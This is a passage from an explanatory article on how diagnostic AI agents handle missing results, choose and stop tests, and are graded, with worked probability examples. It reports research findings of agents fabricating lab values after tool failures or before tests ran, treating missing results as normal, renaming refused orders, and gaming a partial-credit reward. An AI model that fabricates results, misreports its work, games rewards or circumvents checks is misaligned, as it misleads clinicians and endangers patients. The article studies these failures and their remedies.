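Careful case selection can make a missing result a stronger clue. If a benchmark admits a heart attack case only when the record includes an ECG, *r*<sub>1</sub> is 100%, and the reply "ECG unavailable" rules out a heart attack. The filter is reasonable, because nobody could fairly grade the case without the ECG. But on a real ward, a missing ECG doesn't rule out a heart attack, and is a reason to do an ECG quickly.

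Designers could weaken the clue by randomly withholding some of the results they have. If the lipase simulator hid half of its recorded values, "N/A" would lower the probability of pancreatitis only to about 15%. But the agent would then have less evidence in every case.

An agent can benefit from the clue without doing this arithmetic. If developers train it on thousands of archived cases and reward correct diagnoses, it can learn that an unavailable test usually means a wrong guess. MedAction even prompts the model to change diagnostic direction when key tests are unavailable and to consider diseases that other tests can confirm. In a later experiment, Hsu and colleagues state in the ordering tool's description that "UNAVAILABLE" means the test is not part of this case's work-up.

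The advice may well help an agent score better on archived cases, but it would be dangerous in a hospital. If the CT scanner breaks down while the breathless woman is waiting, she is still just as likely to have a clot, so the agent should not start looking for a disease it can confirm without a scanner.

Still, agents seem to need practice with missing results. Hsu and colleagues trained a model on idealised work-ups, reconstructed from case reports, in which every test returned something useful. The model learned the format but did no better than the untrained model with a good prompt, and it easily got stuck when a case didn't follow the ideal sequence. Training on work-ups in which stronger models had dealt with unavailable and inconclusive results helped much more. Those work-ups also differed in other ways, so the missing results may not explain all of the improvement.

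### How agents respond

The best response is often to order another test for the same condition. If there is no lipase result, an agent could order amylase, an older blood test for pancreatitis, or a CT of the abdomen. It has to interpret the new result using the substitute's own sensitivity and specificity. If nobody can scan the breathless woman's lungs, an ultrasound of her legs might find a clot in a vein, which would make a clot in the lungs much more likely. A clear ultrasound would help less, because the whole clot may already have moved to her lungs.

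The agent can also ask the patient more questions. It is easy to ask about alcohol or gallstones, both common causes of pancreatitis, and the answers may change the probability of pancreatitis enough to change the plan. This is less reliable in MIRA's simulation, because the simulated patient denies any symptom that the record doesn't mention.

If neither option helps, the agent should keep the disease on the differential diagnosis with its probability unchanged and report the missing result at the end, for example as "lipase not measured, pancreatitis not excluded". This requires a final report with room for such a sentence, which MIRA's Admission tool doesn't provide.

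One worse response is to repeat the order. In the benchmark by Schwethelm and colleagues, excessive requests made up between 0.16% and 30.64% of all tool calls, with the highest share in the smallest model, Qwen3.5 2B. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the share was 10.16% when it reasoned very little and 0.39% when it reasoned at length. These figures also include repeats of orders that had already succeeded and calls that exceeded a request limit, so repeats after a missing result must be less common than these totals.

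Forbidding an agent to repeat tests may not stop it from doing so. MedAction's main prompt lists the unavailable tests at every turn and includes an instruction not to order them again. In the later experiment, which used a different prompt and rewarded the model for documented tests as well as correct diagnoses, the model sometimes ordered equivalent tests under different names. Hsu and colleagues added a penalty for these duplicates, which they identified with another language model.

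Treating a missing result as normal is more dangerous, because the list of orders doesn't show the mistake. An agent that reads "D-dimer: N/A" and later writes "no evidence of a clot" has counted the missing result as evidence against a clot. Inventing a value is worse, since a doctor who reads "D-dimer 0.3, normal" has no reason to doubt it.

The best measurements of these two errors come from general-purpose agents. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) forced a model to call a tool, then gave it a reply with no usable answer. The tasks covered 16 fields, including medical results, where one task was to look up a patient's latest haemoglobin. The researchers counted a response as dishonest if it stated a value the tool had not supplied, read missing data as zero or "none", or gave a false reason for withholding a value.

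With ordinary instructions, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, gave dishonest responses in 14.1% of 688 trials. The rate depended mostly on how the tool reported the failure:

| What the tool returned | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|
| An error message (server fault or timeout) | 0% |
| "OK", with no data | 8.1% |
| "OK", with outdated or expired data | 18.6% |
| "OK", with a garbled value | 23.3% |
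| "OK", with the value blacked out | 45.3% |

A bare "N/A" in a long column of laboratory values is more like the "OK, no data" reply than an error message. MedAction's full sentence about equipment and staff is harder to overlook, though clumsier to read.

Sethi and colleagues also reduced dishonest responses to 0.87% by telling the model to begin each answer with a line stating whether the tool had returned a usable value. Instructions to check the tool's output helped less when they didn't give the model an explicit way to report failure. The researchers found no instructions for handling tool failures in the standard prompts of nine widely used agent frameworks. The main experiment used a single model, and another model from the same family graded it, so the exact rates may not apply to a diagnostic agent. Still, the difference between a clear failure message and a silent failure is large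 enough that developers should take it seriously.

Sometimes the model invents a result before the test has run. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined failed runs by 13 general-purpose models and found fabricated tool use in 0% to 42.5% of them, depending on the model. In many of these runs, the model wrote a test order and a final answer in a single response. The program running the model accepted the answer and never carried out the order, so the answer contained the result that the model predicted. The program contributes to this error as much as the model does, and can prevent it by stopping the model as soon as it has written an order. The program can also compare every test value in the agent's final report with the results that the tools returned.

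### Delayed, refused and unobtainable results

The right response depends on why the result is missing, which somebody in the hospital can usually find out. The record system should therefore return a specific status, such as "sample in the laboratory", "patient declined" or "scanner out of service", because a blank field would leave the agent to guess the reason.

If a result is delayed, the agent should leave the probability unchanged, note when the result is due and continue with whatever doesn't depend on it. Ordering the test again only adds to the queue. The agent should not close the case while a result that could change the diagnosis or treatment is pending. It should also consider whether the patient can safely wait. Suppose the breathless woman's D-dimer is positive, which puts her probability of a clot at 28%, and the scanner is busy for the next four hours. Doctors sometimes start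 a blood thinner before the scan if the risk of bleeding is low. The agent should immediately ask a doctor whether to do this. If she leaves the emergency department before a result arrives, a named person has to be responsible for reading it.

When someone refuses a test, the agent first needs to know who refused and why. A patient may decline a CT for a suspected clot because she fears radiation or might be pregnant, and a doctor can then explain the risks and offer an alternative. Her refusal doesn't make a clot any less likely. A radiologist may decline the same scan because the patient's kidneys are too weak for the contrast dye, which the agent should add to its notes. If the radiologist declines because a clot seems improbable, the agent should weigh that as a second opinion, not as a negative scan. The agent should not resubmit the order under another name or exaggerate the symptoms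 to get it approved in any of these cases. The renamed orders in MedAction were harmless because the hospital was simulated, but on a real ward they would bypass a safety check.

Some results are only temporarily unavailable. If red blood cells burst in the sample tube, the laboratory may reject the sample or report a falsely high potassium value. The agent should then ask for a fresh sample, one of the few cases where it should repeat an order. If the hospital doesn't offer the test, the agent should look for a substitute. If there is none and the disease is dangerous, it should ask a doctor whether to treat without the result or transfer the patient to a hospital that can do the test.

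A result missing from the hospital's records may also exist somewhere else. The pneumonia patients excluded from MIRA's benchmark had chest X-rays, which their doctors could view on a disc or read about in a written report. A diagnostic agent connected only to the hospital's own records would not find them. Before ordering another X-ray, the agent should ask the patient whether one has already been taken.

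## How should the agent choose the next test, and when should it stop?

Looking at an X-ray that the patient has already had takes almost no time or money. A new test takes more of both and can do harm, so the agent needs to judge how much the result would be worth. One measure is expected information gain, which is how much the result should reduce uncertainty about the diagnosis. Another is decision value, which is how much better off the patient should be because the result changes what somebody does next. The same test can score high on one measure and low on the other.

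### Information gain and decision thresholds

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. For a disease with probability *p*, the uncertainty, or entropy, is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* − (1 − *p*) log<sub>2</sub> (1 − *p*)

Entropy is 1 bit when the disease is as likely as not, and 0 when the agent is certain either way. The expected information gain of a test is the entropy before it minus the average entropy after it:

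gain = *H*(*p*) − Σ<sub>*r*</sub> P(*r*) *H*(*p<sub>r</sub>*)

where the sum runs over the possible results *r*, P(*r*) is the probability of each result, and *p<sub>r</sub>* is the post-test probability that it leads to.

Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of a pulmonary embolism, and the D-dimer test has the same illustrative sensitivity (95%) and specificity (40%) as before. Of 1,000 such patients, 100 have a clot, and the test flags 95 of them, along with 540 of the 900 without one. A positive result raises the probability to 95 out of 635, or 15%, and a negative result lowers it to 5 out of 365, or 1.4%. Entropy starts at 0.469 bits. It falls to 0.104 after a negative result but rises to 0.609 after a positive one, because 15% is closer to 50% than 10% is. The expected entropy after the test is 0.425 bits, so the expected gain is only about 0.04 bits, compared with 0.469 for a perfect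 test.

By this measure the D-dimer hardly seems worth doing. But doctors don't need certainty before they act. In 1980, the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published a threshold model of such decisions. In its simplest form, an action brings a benefit *b* to a patient with the disease and does a harm *h* to a patient without it. The action is worthwhile on average when the probability of disease is above

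threshold = *h* / (*h* + *b*)

A test has decision value only if at least one of its results would move the probability across that threshold.

Suppose the action is a CT scan that finds every clot, and the threshold is 2%. This threshold implies that missing a clot is 49 times as bad as scanning someone who doesn't have one. Patients with a 10% chance of a clot would all get a scan. If they all have a D-dimer test first, the chance drops to 1.4% for the 365 who test negative. That is below the threshold, so their work-up for a clot ends.

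The benefit is easy to work out. If an unnecessary scan counts as 1 unit of harm and a missed clot as 49, scanning all 1,000 patients does 900 units of harm. Testing first leads to 540 unnecessary scans and 5 missed clots, or 785 units in total. The D-dimer is therefore worth ordering as long as the blood test itself is less than about a ninth as bad as an unnecessary scan. In general form,

value = Σ<sub>*r*</sub> P(*r*) max<sub>*a*</sub> *U*(*a*, *r*) − max<sub>*a*</sub> Σ<sub>*r*</sub> P(*r*) *U*(*a*, *r*) − *c*

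where *U*(*a*, *r*) is how well the patient can expect to do if the doctor takes action *a* after result *r*, and *c* is the burden of the test. If the best action is the same for every result, the first two terms cancel and only the burden remains.

The breathless woman from the earlier sections had a 20% chance of a clot. The same D-dimer would gain about 0.08 bits for her, nearly twice as much as for the lower-risk patient. But she would need the scan whatever the result, because even a negative one would leave her risk at 3%, still above the threshold. An agent that ranked tests by information gain would therefore value the D-dimer more for her, even though it is more useful for the lower-risk patient. It would also rank her creatinine test low because the result provides almost no information about clots, even though it helps a doctor decide whether she can safely have the contrast dye.

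Developers still mostly use information gain, because it requires only probabilities. Decision value also requires judging how bad each mistake would be for every disease and patient. Such judgments had less influence on Pathfinder's advice about what to examine next, but that program only chose among features on a microscope slide. The harm each test could do matters far more when choosing between a blood test and a scan.

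### Simulating the results first

ACTMED, a system built by Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues, uses a language model to estimate information gain before anyone performs a test. It replaces the hand-made probability tables of older programs with results that the model makes up. Each round has five steps:

1. The model reads what is known about the patient and estimates the probability of the disease.
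2. For each available test, it writes several results that this patient might plausibly get.
3. For each imagined result, it estimates the probability of the disease again.
4. The program calculates how far the new probabilities lie from the original one and recommends the test with the largest average shift.
5. A clinician reviews the recommendation and carries out the test, and the real result joins the record.

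The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for an original probability *p* and a new one *q* is

KL(*q* ‖ *p*) = *q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

In the 10% example, a positive D-dimer scores 0.02 bits and a negative one 0.09. Their weighted average is 0.044, the same as the information gain above. The two methods always agree when the new probabilities average to the original one. Probabilities updated with Bayes' theorem always do, but a language model's estimates may not. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues preferred the KL divergence because a useless test can leave a wrong estimate near zero, and that estimate's low entropy then makes the test look informative.

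The imagined results also need to vary, so the prompt includes instructions to avoid population averages and to imagine results both with and without the disease. The formula weights all imagined results equally, so including both kinds could distort the average when the disease is unlikely.

The main experiments used GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini to diagnose chronic kidney disease, hepatitis C and diabetes in about 1,000 patients in all, with at most three tests per patient. Both models diagnosed kidney disease almost perfectly, so that task could not show which method of choosing tests was better. On hepatitis and diabetes, ACTMED was more accurate than choosing tests at random, using a fixed set of three, or letting the same model choose by its own reasoning. When the model chose for itself, it mostly picked the tests that are best for the average patient, regardless of the patient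 it was diagnosing.

One hepatitis case shows how the calculation accounts for overlap between tests. In the first round, the liver enzyme AST scored highest, at 0.316, and a related enzyme, ALT, scored 0.172. After the AST result came back, the score for ALT fell to 0.014. Both enzymes leak from damaged liver cells, so measuring ALT would mostly have repeated the AST result.

ACTMED was more accurate than the same model given every test result. Extra results would not lower a perfect reasoner's accuracy on average, so they probably misled the model. This makes careful test selection more useful for now, but part of the advantage might disappear with a model that interprets results better.

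Three clinicians and two senior medical students judged ACTMED's choices reasonable in 94.5% of 450 test decisions. But the evidence is narrow, because each task was a yes-or-no question about one disease, whereas the breathless woman could have any of half a dozen. The experiments also gave all tests the same cost, because setting realistic costs would have required expert input.

ACTMED's formula accounts for cost by dividing the information gain by the logarithm of the cost. Using the logarithm can change which test ranks first. Suppose a D-dimer costs $20, a perfectly accurate CT scan costs $600, and the pre-test probability is 10%. The D-dimer gives almost three times as much information per dollar as the scan, but the scan gives about five times as much per unit of log-cost, so ACTMED would choose the scan first.

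### A panel of simulated doctors

Microsoft's MAI-DxO (MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator) leaves the weighing of tests to written debate. Nori and colleagues designed it with physicians. A single language model plays five doctors in turn:

| Role | Task |
|---|---|
| Dr. Hypothesis | Keeps the three most likely diagnoses, with probabilities, and revises them after each finding |
| Dr. Test-Chooser | Picks up to three tests per round that best separate the leading diagnoses |
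| Dr. Challenger | Looks for contradictory evidence and proposes tests that could disprove the favourite |
| Dr. Stewardship | Argues for cheaper equivalents and vetoes expensive tests of low yield |
| Dr. Checklist | Checks that test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent |

After the debate, the panel asks questions, orders tests or, if its certainty is above a threshold, commits to a diagnosis. An optional budget tracker estimates the total cost so far and the cost of each proposed test, and the panel can then cancel an order. Another version runs several panels independently, and a further panel chooses the final diagnosis.

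In one NEJM case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3 model, given a plain prompt, focused on antibiotic toxicity, ordered a brain MRI, an EEG and other tests, and reached a wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. In the panel's first round, Dr. Hypothesis suggested a poison taken inside the hospital, because of when the symptoms began. The panel asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests, and the simulated patient admitted drinking it. A blood test for toxic alcohols then showed raised acetone, and the panel made the correct diagnosis for $795.

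The question was such good value partly because of the pricing. All the questions before a test order count as one $300 visit, so an extra question in the same visit is free. The gatekeeper's truthful answers also helped, since a real patient might deny drinking hand sanitizer. Even so, a good history often narrows a diagnosis at little cost, and o3 could have asked the same question.

Nori and colleagues picked this case from those where the two set-ups disagreed, so it shows how the method works but not how often it helps. On all 304 cases, the panel without a budget raised o3's accuracy from 78.6% to 81.9% and cut the average bill from $7,850 to $4,735. Accuracy rose more for weaker models, while the gains for o3 and o4-mini were too small to distinguish from chance, though their savings were clear. A strong model may already know which diseases to consider and benefit mainly from having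 to justify each test.

The experiment compares the whole panel with a plain prompt, so it can't show which of the five roles matters most. The prompt also calls for Bayesian updating, but no program does the calculation, and the model just writes down plausible numbers. ACTMED's numbers come from a model too, but a program averages and compares them.

### Learning to choose tests

Another approach is to train the model on practice cases until it chooses better tests without an explicit calculation. In MedAction, Hsu and colleagues did this mainly by having the model imitate two stronger models, GPT-5.4-mini and Baichuan-M3, which worked through the 2,896 cases. The researchers also started new runs from intermediate points in the original ones, because the same findings can justify more than one next test.

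They then filtered the runs using medical knowledge graphs, which are networks that link related diseases, tests and findings. One filter counts the links between the model's leading diagnosis and the correct one, and cuts the run after the last turn at which the leading diagnosis was at least as close to the correct one as the first guess. The other checks whether the tests ordered in a turn were related to the diagnoses the model then added or dropped, and removes the turn if they lie more than three links apart on average. Partly successful runs can therefore still supply good examples.

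The filtered set held 32,681 training examples. A doctor reviewed runs on 100 rare-disease cases without knowing which model had produced each run. The share of tests the doctor considered redundant fell from 49.1% before training to 18.4% after, and the share considered appropriate rose from 39.9% to 66.5%. This is only one doctor's judgment, but the improvements are large.

In a later experiment, Hsu and colleagues added reinforcement learning, in which the model tries cases itself and receives a numerical reward. They used a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B. It attempted each case eight times, and training made the choices from the better attempts more likely. The reward was

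*R* = *D* + min(*S*, 0.4) − 0.02 *P* + 0.1 *F*

where *D* is 1 for a correct diagnosis and 0 otherwise, *P* penalises repeated tests and *F* rewards readable output. *S* is the score for test choice. It counts the tests that appear in the original case report and did not push the leading diagnosis further from the truth, then divides by the number of different tests that the agent ordered or the report mentions.

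Suppose a report mentions six tests, and the agent orders three of them plus one that isn't in the report. If its leading diagnosis gets worse after one of the three, *S* is 2/7, or 0.29. Simple overlap with the report would have given 3/7. The cap of 0.4 keeps the agent from earning more by copying the report's tests than by finding the disease.

When the model was trained with a reward for the diagnosis but none for test choice, it correctly diagnosed 69% of cases on one benchmark and 64% on a harder set of rare diseases. Rewarding test choice by simple overlap raised these figures to 75% and 73%, and the reward described above raised them to 77% and 73%. The two test-choice rewards differed more in how often the leading diagnosis moved away from the truth after a test, which happened 15.2% of the time with simple overlap and 4.6% with the reward described above.

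The experiment also shows how easily an agent can exploit a badly chosen reward. When Hsu and colleagues gave partial credit for tests or diagnoses that only resembled the right ones, the model learned to order similar-sounding tests that didn't help, or to name the wrong disease in the right organ. Without a setting that encourages variety, it tended to order the same common panels for every patient. The final reward has no term for price, pain, radiation or delay. The only penalty for a needless scan is a slightly lower *S*, and if the case report included that scan, the agent could get credit for ordering it.

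Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Latent Diagnostic Trajectory Learning for Sequential Clinical Diagnosis*, brought information gain into the training itself. One language model, the planner, chooses the next kind of test, and another, the diagnoser, names a disease and states whether it is confident. The researchers call the path of tests "latent" because hospital records don't say which path would have been best. They score each step by how much it increases the probability that the diagnoser gives to the true disease *y*:

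*IG* = log P(*y* | findings after the test) − log P(*y* | findings before it)

The planner then learns to choose each test with a probability proportional to exp(*IG*/*τ*), where *τ* controls how strongly it prefers the best one. Suppose a patient has appendicitis, and imaging would raise the probability of that diagnosis to 80%, blood tests to 50% and a physical examination to 44%. With *τ* = 1, the training target is to choose imaging 46% of the time, blood tests 29% and the examination 25%. Calculating these targets requires the true diagnosis and each test's actual result, which the planner won't have when it chooses tests after training.

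On abdominal cases from MIMIC-IV, the system reached 93.4% accuracy with the trained planner and 84.8% when it picked tests at random. The trained planner also stopped after a single test more often. But for diverticulitis, an inflammation of pouches in the bowel wall, accuracy was lower with the trained planner (78.8%) than with random choices (90.4%).

The task was also much easier than a real work-up, with only four possible diseases and three broad choices (examination, laboratory tests or imaging). The trained system used Llama-3-8B, a small model. When Shen and colleagues ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek's chat model in the same loop without training them, all four scored between 95% and 97%. Most of them used all three kinds of test more often than the trained system did. The training could still be worthwhile for a hospital that must run a small model on its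 own computers, but a stronger model may be the simpler way to get an accurate diagnosis.

### When to stop

Stopping uses the same calculation as choosing a test. If no available test is worth its burden, the agent should stop. To do this exactly, it would have to look ahead through every sequence of tests and results. If *s* is everything known so far and *L*(*s*) is the expected harm of acting on it now, the smallest achievable total of harm and burden is

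*V*(*s*) = min { *L*(*s*), min<sub>*T*</sub> [ *c*(*T*) + Σ<sub>*r*</sub> P(*r* | *s*, *T*) *V*(*s*, *r*) ] }

where *T* runs over the available tests and *c*(*T*) is the burden of each. This is a Bellman equation, the standard tool for planning a series of decisions. Wu and Rus (2026), in *Safe to Stop?*, describe recent work by Foo and Chang that applies it to medical prediction. The difficulty is the number of branches. With ten tests and three possible results for each, looking just three tests ahead means considering 19,440 sequences.

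ACTMED looks only one test ahead. It continues only if at least one test has a large enough expected KL divergence. The threshold is the divergence that would result from moving the current probability a set fraction of the way towards 50%, the system's cutoff between "disease" and "no disease". Stricter settings reduced the number of tests. With GPT-4o, the average for diabetes fell from 2.27 to 1.69 out of three, and Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues report accuracy at least comparable to that of methods that used all three.

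The 50% line would be dangerous when the suspected disease is a clot. At a probability of 10%, moving halfway to 50% means reaching 30%, a shift of 0.22 bits, but the D-dimer test offers only 0.04 bits. If it were the only test left, the agent would stop and report no clot in a patient with a 10% chance of having one. With the line at 2%, the required shift falls to about 0.015 bits, so the agent orders the D-dimer. The line should differ from disease to disease because it depends on the consequences of a wrong diagnosis.

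Most other agents use simpler rules, which react very differently when the model's stated confidence is wrong:

| Rule | If confidence is too high | If confidence is too low |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at a confidence threshold | Stops early, often on a wrong diagnosis | Keeps ordering tests |
| Maximum number of turns | Rarely applies, because the agent has already stopped | Ends the work-up whether or not it is complete |
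| Maximum budget | Rarely applies, because the agent has spent little | Blocks later tests, perhaps including the decisive one |
| Minimum work-up before a diagnosis | Prevents the earliest mistakes | Makes little difference |

Turn limits and budgets reduce waste but do almost nothing to protect against an overconfident agent. They are also the same whether a patient is easy or hard to diagnose. In MAI-DxO, tighter budgets saved money but lowered accuracy by increasing amounts.

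A minimum work-up has some experimental support. *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) split 1,035 cases into pieces and revealed them to language models over several turns. Waiting until later turns to ask for a diagnosis improved the accuracy of the first answer the models committed to, by 62.6% in the best case. Developers could easily apply the idea by locking the diagnosis tool for the first few turns. Emergencies would need an exception, since a patient with an obvious heart attack shouldn't have to wait while the agent asks more questions.

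### Whether the stated confidence means anything

A model is well calibrated if, among all the diagnoses it gives with 90% confidence, 90% are right. If only 60% are right, an agent that stops testing at 90% confidence will be wrong 40% of the time, rather than the 10% its designers expected. They can correct a consistent bias like this by checking past cases and raising the threshold, but that won't help if the model's confidence is about as high for wrong diagnoses as for right ones.

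Wu and Rus found almost exactly that. They tested an agent on 1,834 emergency patients with abdominal pain from the Boston records, using Qwen2.5-7B, a small model they trained for the task. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong diagnosis looks riskier than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect signal scores 1. The agent's own signal for when to stop scored 0.552, while the probability it gave to its leading diagnosis scored 0.715.

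They then trained a separate program to estimate the risk that the current diagnosis is wrong. It uses the agent's probabilities for all nine possible diagnoses, how evenly they are spread, how many results are missing and how far the work-up has gone. It scored 0.853. In the simplest version of their system, called CROS, the agent stops as soon as the estimated risk falls below a fixed level. If that hasn't happened after a set number of tests, the system passes the case to a doctor.

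The version of CROS that mixes several such rules diagnosed 78.8% of patients and got 16.9% of those wrong. With its own stopping rule, the agent diagnosed everyone and got 30.8% wrong. Part of the improvement comes from referring hard cases to a doctor, so it is fairer to count errors among all patients. Per 1,000 patients, CROS gave 133 wrong diagnoses and referred 212 people, while the agent alone gave 308 wrong diagnoses. CROS also used fewer tests, 0.68 per patient compared with 1.53.

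Wu and Rus also propose a way to check a stopping rule before anyone relies on it. A hospital fixes the rule, applies it to *n* new cases, and counts the diagnoses *M* and the errors *E*. If the highest acceptable error rate is *α*, the probability of seeing so few errors from a rule that is only just unacceptable is

P(Binomial(*M*, *α*) ≤ *E*)

In one check, *α* was 25% and the rule made 48 errors in 282 diagnoses. A true error rate of 25% would have produced about 70. A second test checks that the rule diagnoses enough patients, because a system could avoid every error by referring everyone.

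This guarantee holds only if nobody has used the new cases to design the rule. Wu and Rus had already seen their new cases, so they call the results exploratory. The mixed rule also passed in only 6 of 20 repeats that split the development data differently. An acceptable average can also hide poor results for one disease. A hospital could reasonably adopt the idea of a separate risk estimate, but it would have to fit and test the estimate on its own patients.

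The same study found that more testing did not reliably help. When the researchers forced the agent to continue, its error rate was 28.3% from the history alone, 27.5% after one test and 34.3% after the full work-up. By contrast, Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, found that the accuracy of Llama-3.1 and GPT-4.1 rose steadily as the models received more of each case. The results may differ because Ren and colleagues revealed more of a written case or a conversation with a patient, while many of the later tests in the Boston records had no result. Wu and Rus's small model may also have handled long histories badly. An agent should allow for the possibility that another test could make its diagnosis less accurate as well as waste money.

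Ren and colleagues compared 27 ways of estimating a model's confidence as the share of the case available to it grew from 1% to 100%. Some methods use the probabilities of the words in the answer, which can mislead when the answer contains long medical terms. In one wrong diagnosis of "anticholinergic toxicity", the model gave the first fragment, "Ant", a low probability, but the remaining fragments were almost inevitable after that, so the average was still high, at 0.754. Other methods ask the same question several times and measure agreement. A model that always answers "flu" to a fever will get a perfect agreement score even when the patient has something else.

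Asking the model for a confidence score from 0 to 100 worked better in one respect. For GPT-4.1, the correlation between average confidence and average accuracy was at least 0.98 on all three sets of cases. But each correlation is based on only six points, one for each amount of information. It shows that confidence rises as the model gets more information, and a model could achieve the same correlation while being far too confident throughout. The scores were less effective at separating right diagnoses from wrong ones, and did so poorly on cases adapted from medical exams.

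Their own method, MedConf, retrieves the typical symptoms of the proposed disease from medical texts and marks each one as supported, missing or contradicted by what the patient has said. For a patient with stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever, it gave appendicitis a confidence of only 30 because several important signs were still unknown. Its confidence scores separated right from wrong diagnoses better than the existing methods did on all three sets. The list of missing signs also tells the agent what to ask next.

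During a long work-up, the agent's confidence can also change without new evidence. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) found, in conversations that weren't specifically medical, that persuasion by the user can make a model's calibration worse. A patient who insists that it's only asthma could push the agent towards stopping without adding any evidence. It is a better sign when confidence changes in response to new findings. *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, in simulated oral exams, larger changes in confidence after new information were associated with larger improvements in the diagnosis. A developer could log the agent's confidence at every turn and flag any jump that doesn't follow a new result.

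### What money leaves out

Each of these calculations needs a measure of each test's burden, and researchers often use its price. Nori and colleagues took their prices from the 2023 price list of a large American health system. Even a rough price discourages an agent from ordering everything. Running the model cost only about $0.15 per case, so an extra round of debate or simulation saves money if it avoids even one blood test.

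But a cheaper test can be worse for the patient, so an agent that minimised the bill would sometimes choose the wrong one. A CT scan usually costs less than an MRI, but it exposes the patient to radiation and an MRI doesn't. The radiation matters more for a child than for an eighty-year-old, though the price may be the same. A lumbar puncture, in which a doctor uses a needle to take fluid from around the spinal cord, can cost less than a scan but is much more unpleasant. The agent could also choose different tests at a hospital with different prices, even though the risks to the patient were the same.

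One remedy is for the program to record price, radiation, risk of injury and waiting time separately, and to require a doctor's approval for any invasive test, however cheap. Somebody still has to decide how much radiation is acceptable to avoid an hour's wait, but the decision is then visible and a doctor can change it for a particular patient.

Delay is the hardest burden to estimate, because its harm depends on the disease the agent is trying to find. A rough estimate is the probability of the disease, times the harm per untreated hour, times the number of hours. For suspected chronic kidney disease, waiting a day adds almost no harm. If a patient with a possible clot is stable, waiting an hour for a D-dimer may be worthwhile to avoid a scan. If her blood pressure is falling, the hour could matter more than the price of both tests.

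## How is an agent's work-up graded?

A benchmark that grades only the diagnosis would give full marks to an agent that names the right disease but makes a patient with falling blood pressure wait an hour for a D-dimer. A fuller assessment also considers which needed tests the agent missed, which unnecessary ones it ordered, what the tests cost, what harm they could do, and whether the agent would repeat the same work-up with the same patient. Researchers have workable measures for most of these, but they measure harm least well.

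### Grading the diagnosis

Agents usually write their diagnoses as free text, so a program can't grade them by checking whether the words match. One doctor may write "bacterial endocarditis" and another may also name the bacterium, yet both would treat the infected heart valve the same way. Researchers therefore often use an LLM judge, a language model that compares the agent's diagnosis with the reference diagnosis.

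In Microsoft's SDBench, the judge is o3, which reads the whole case file and follows a rubric written by physicians. The rubric covers the disease, its cause, its place in the body, and how specific and complete the answer is. The table paraphrases the five scores. Its example answers are made up for a case where the breathless woman's reference diagnosis is "pulmonary embolism from a clot in the left calf".

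| Score | Meaning | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Same as the reference, or more specific | Pulmonary embolism from a clot in the left calf |
| 4 | Right disease, with a detail missing or slightly wrong | Pulmonary embolism |
| 3 | Right general category with a major error, or an unrelated diagnosis added | Pulmonary embolism and bacterial pneumonia |
| 2 | Only superficial features in common | Low blood oxygen, cause uncertain |
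| 1 | No meaningful overlap | Panic attack |

A score of 4 or more counts as correct, because the patient's treatment would stay largely the same. That threshold is sensible, but reducing five grades to two hides how much harm a wrong answer could do. "Panic attack" could send the woman home with an untreated clot, while "cause uncertain" would keep her doctors looking, yet both count as wrong. This grading also gives an agent no incentive to express uncertainty, since a lucky guess earns full credit.

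To check the judge, Nori and colleagues had physicians grade 56 diagnoses from their most accurate agent and 56 from human doctors. The physicians and the judge disagreed on only five of the 112, and in four of those the physicians thought the judge had been too strict. The researchers summarised the agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

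where *p*<sub>o</sub> is the share of answers on which the two graders agree and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the share expected from chance alone. Kappa was 0.70 for the agent's diagnoses and 0.87 for the doctors'.

The lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that the judge was worse at grading the agent, because each disagreement lowers kappa more when nearly all the answers are marked correct. Suppose two graders each mark 90% of 56 answers as correct. They would agree on 82% by chance, so three disagreements would lower kappa to 0.70. If they each marked only 20% as correct, the same three disagreements would give a kappa of 0.83.

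A judge might also favour answers phrased like its own. Microsoft's best-scoring set-up used o3, the same model as the judge. GPT-4o powered both MIRA and its judges, so a referee of the MIRA paper raised the same concern and suggested a human check or a judge from another company. Ferber and colleagues had a board-certified physician grade a sample independently. Agreement between the judge and the physician, measured by kappa, was 0.90 for MIRA's diagnoses and 0.96 for the doctors'. In 37 cases the physician graded both MIRA's diagnosis and a doctor's. The judge disagreed with the physician on two of MIRA's diagnoses and one of the doctors'. These results show no sign of favouritism, though a sample of 37 would reveal only a large bias.

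The reference diagnosis can be wrong too, or can depend on something nobody knew when the patient arrived. Ferber and colleagues asked a physician to review 90 cases using only the early data, and the physician agreed with the recorded diagnosis every time. But they had already excluded patients whose disease became apparent only later in their stay, so the result is weak evidence of how often early data are enough in an ordinary emergency department.

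### Pricing the tests

To price a work-up in SDBench, a language model translates each order into one or more CPT codes, the billing codes American doctors use, and a program looks up each code in the 2023 price list. Nori and colleagues report that the system found a code for more than 98% of tests, and a language model estimated a price for the rest. Some of the codes found could still be wrong, since a scan with contrast dye can have a different code and price from the same scan without it.

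Each test order ends the current $300 visit, so a later question or examination costs another $300. Suppose an agent questions the patient, orders $60 of blood tests, asks one more question, orders a $600 scan and names the disease. The bill is $1,260, including two visits. If the agent had asked everything at the start, the bill would have been $960. The pricing therefore discourages the good habit of going back to ask the patient about a surprising result, which a doctor in a hospital can do for almost nothing.

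The bill also stops at the diagnosis, so it leaves out the cost of treating the wrong disease. An agent that guesses from the opening lines of a case will look very cheap. Nori and colleagues present the figures as a consistent way to compare agents, not as exact medical expenses, and report them alongside accuracy.

### Comparing orders with the historical record

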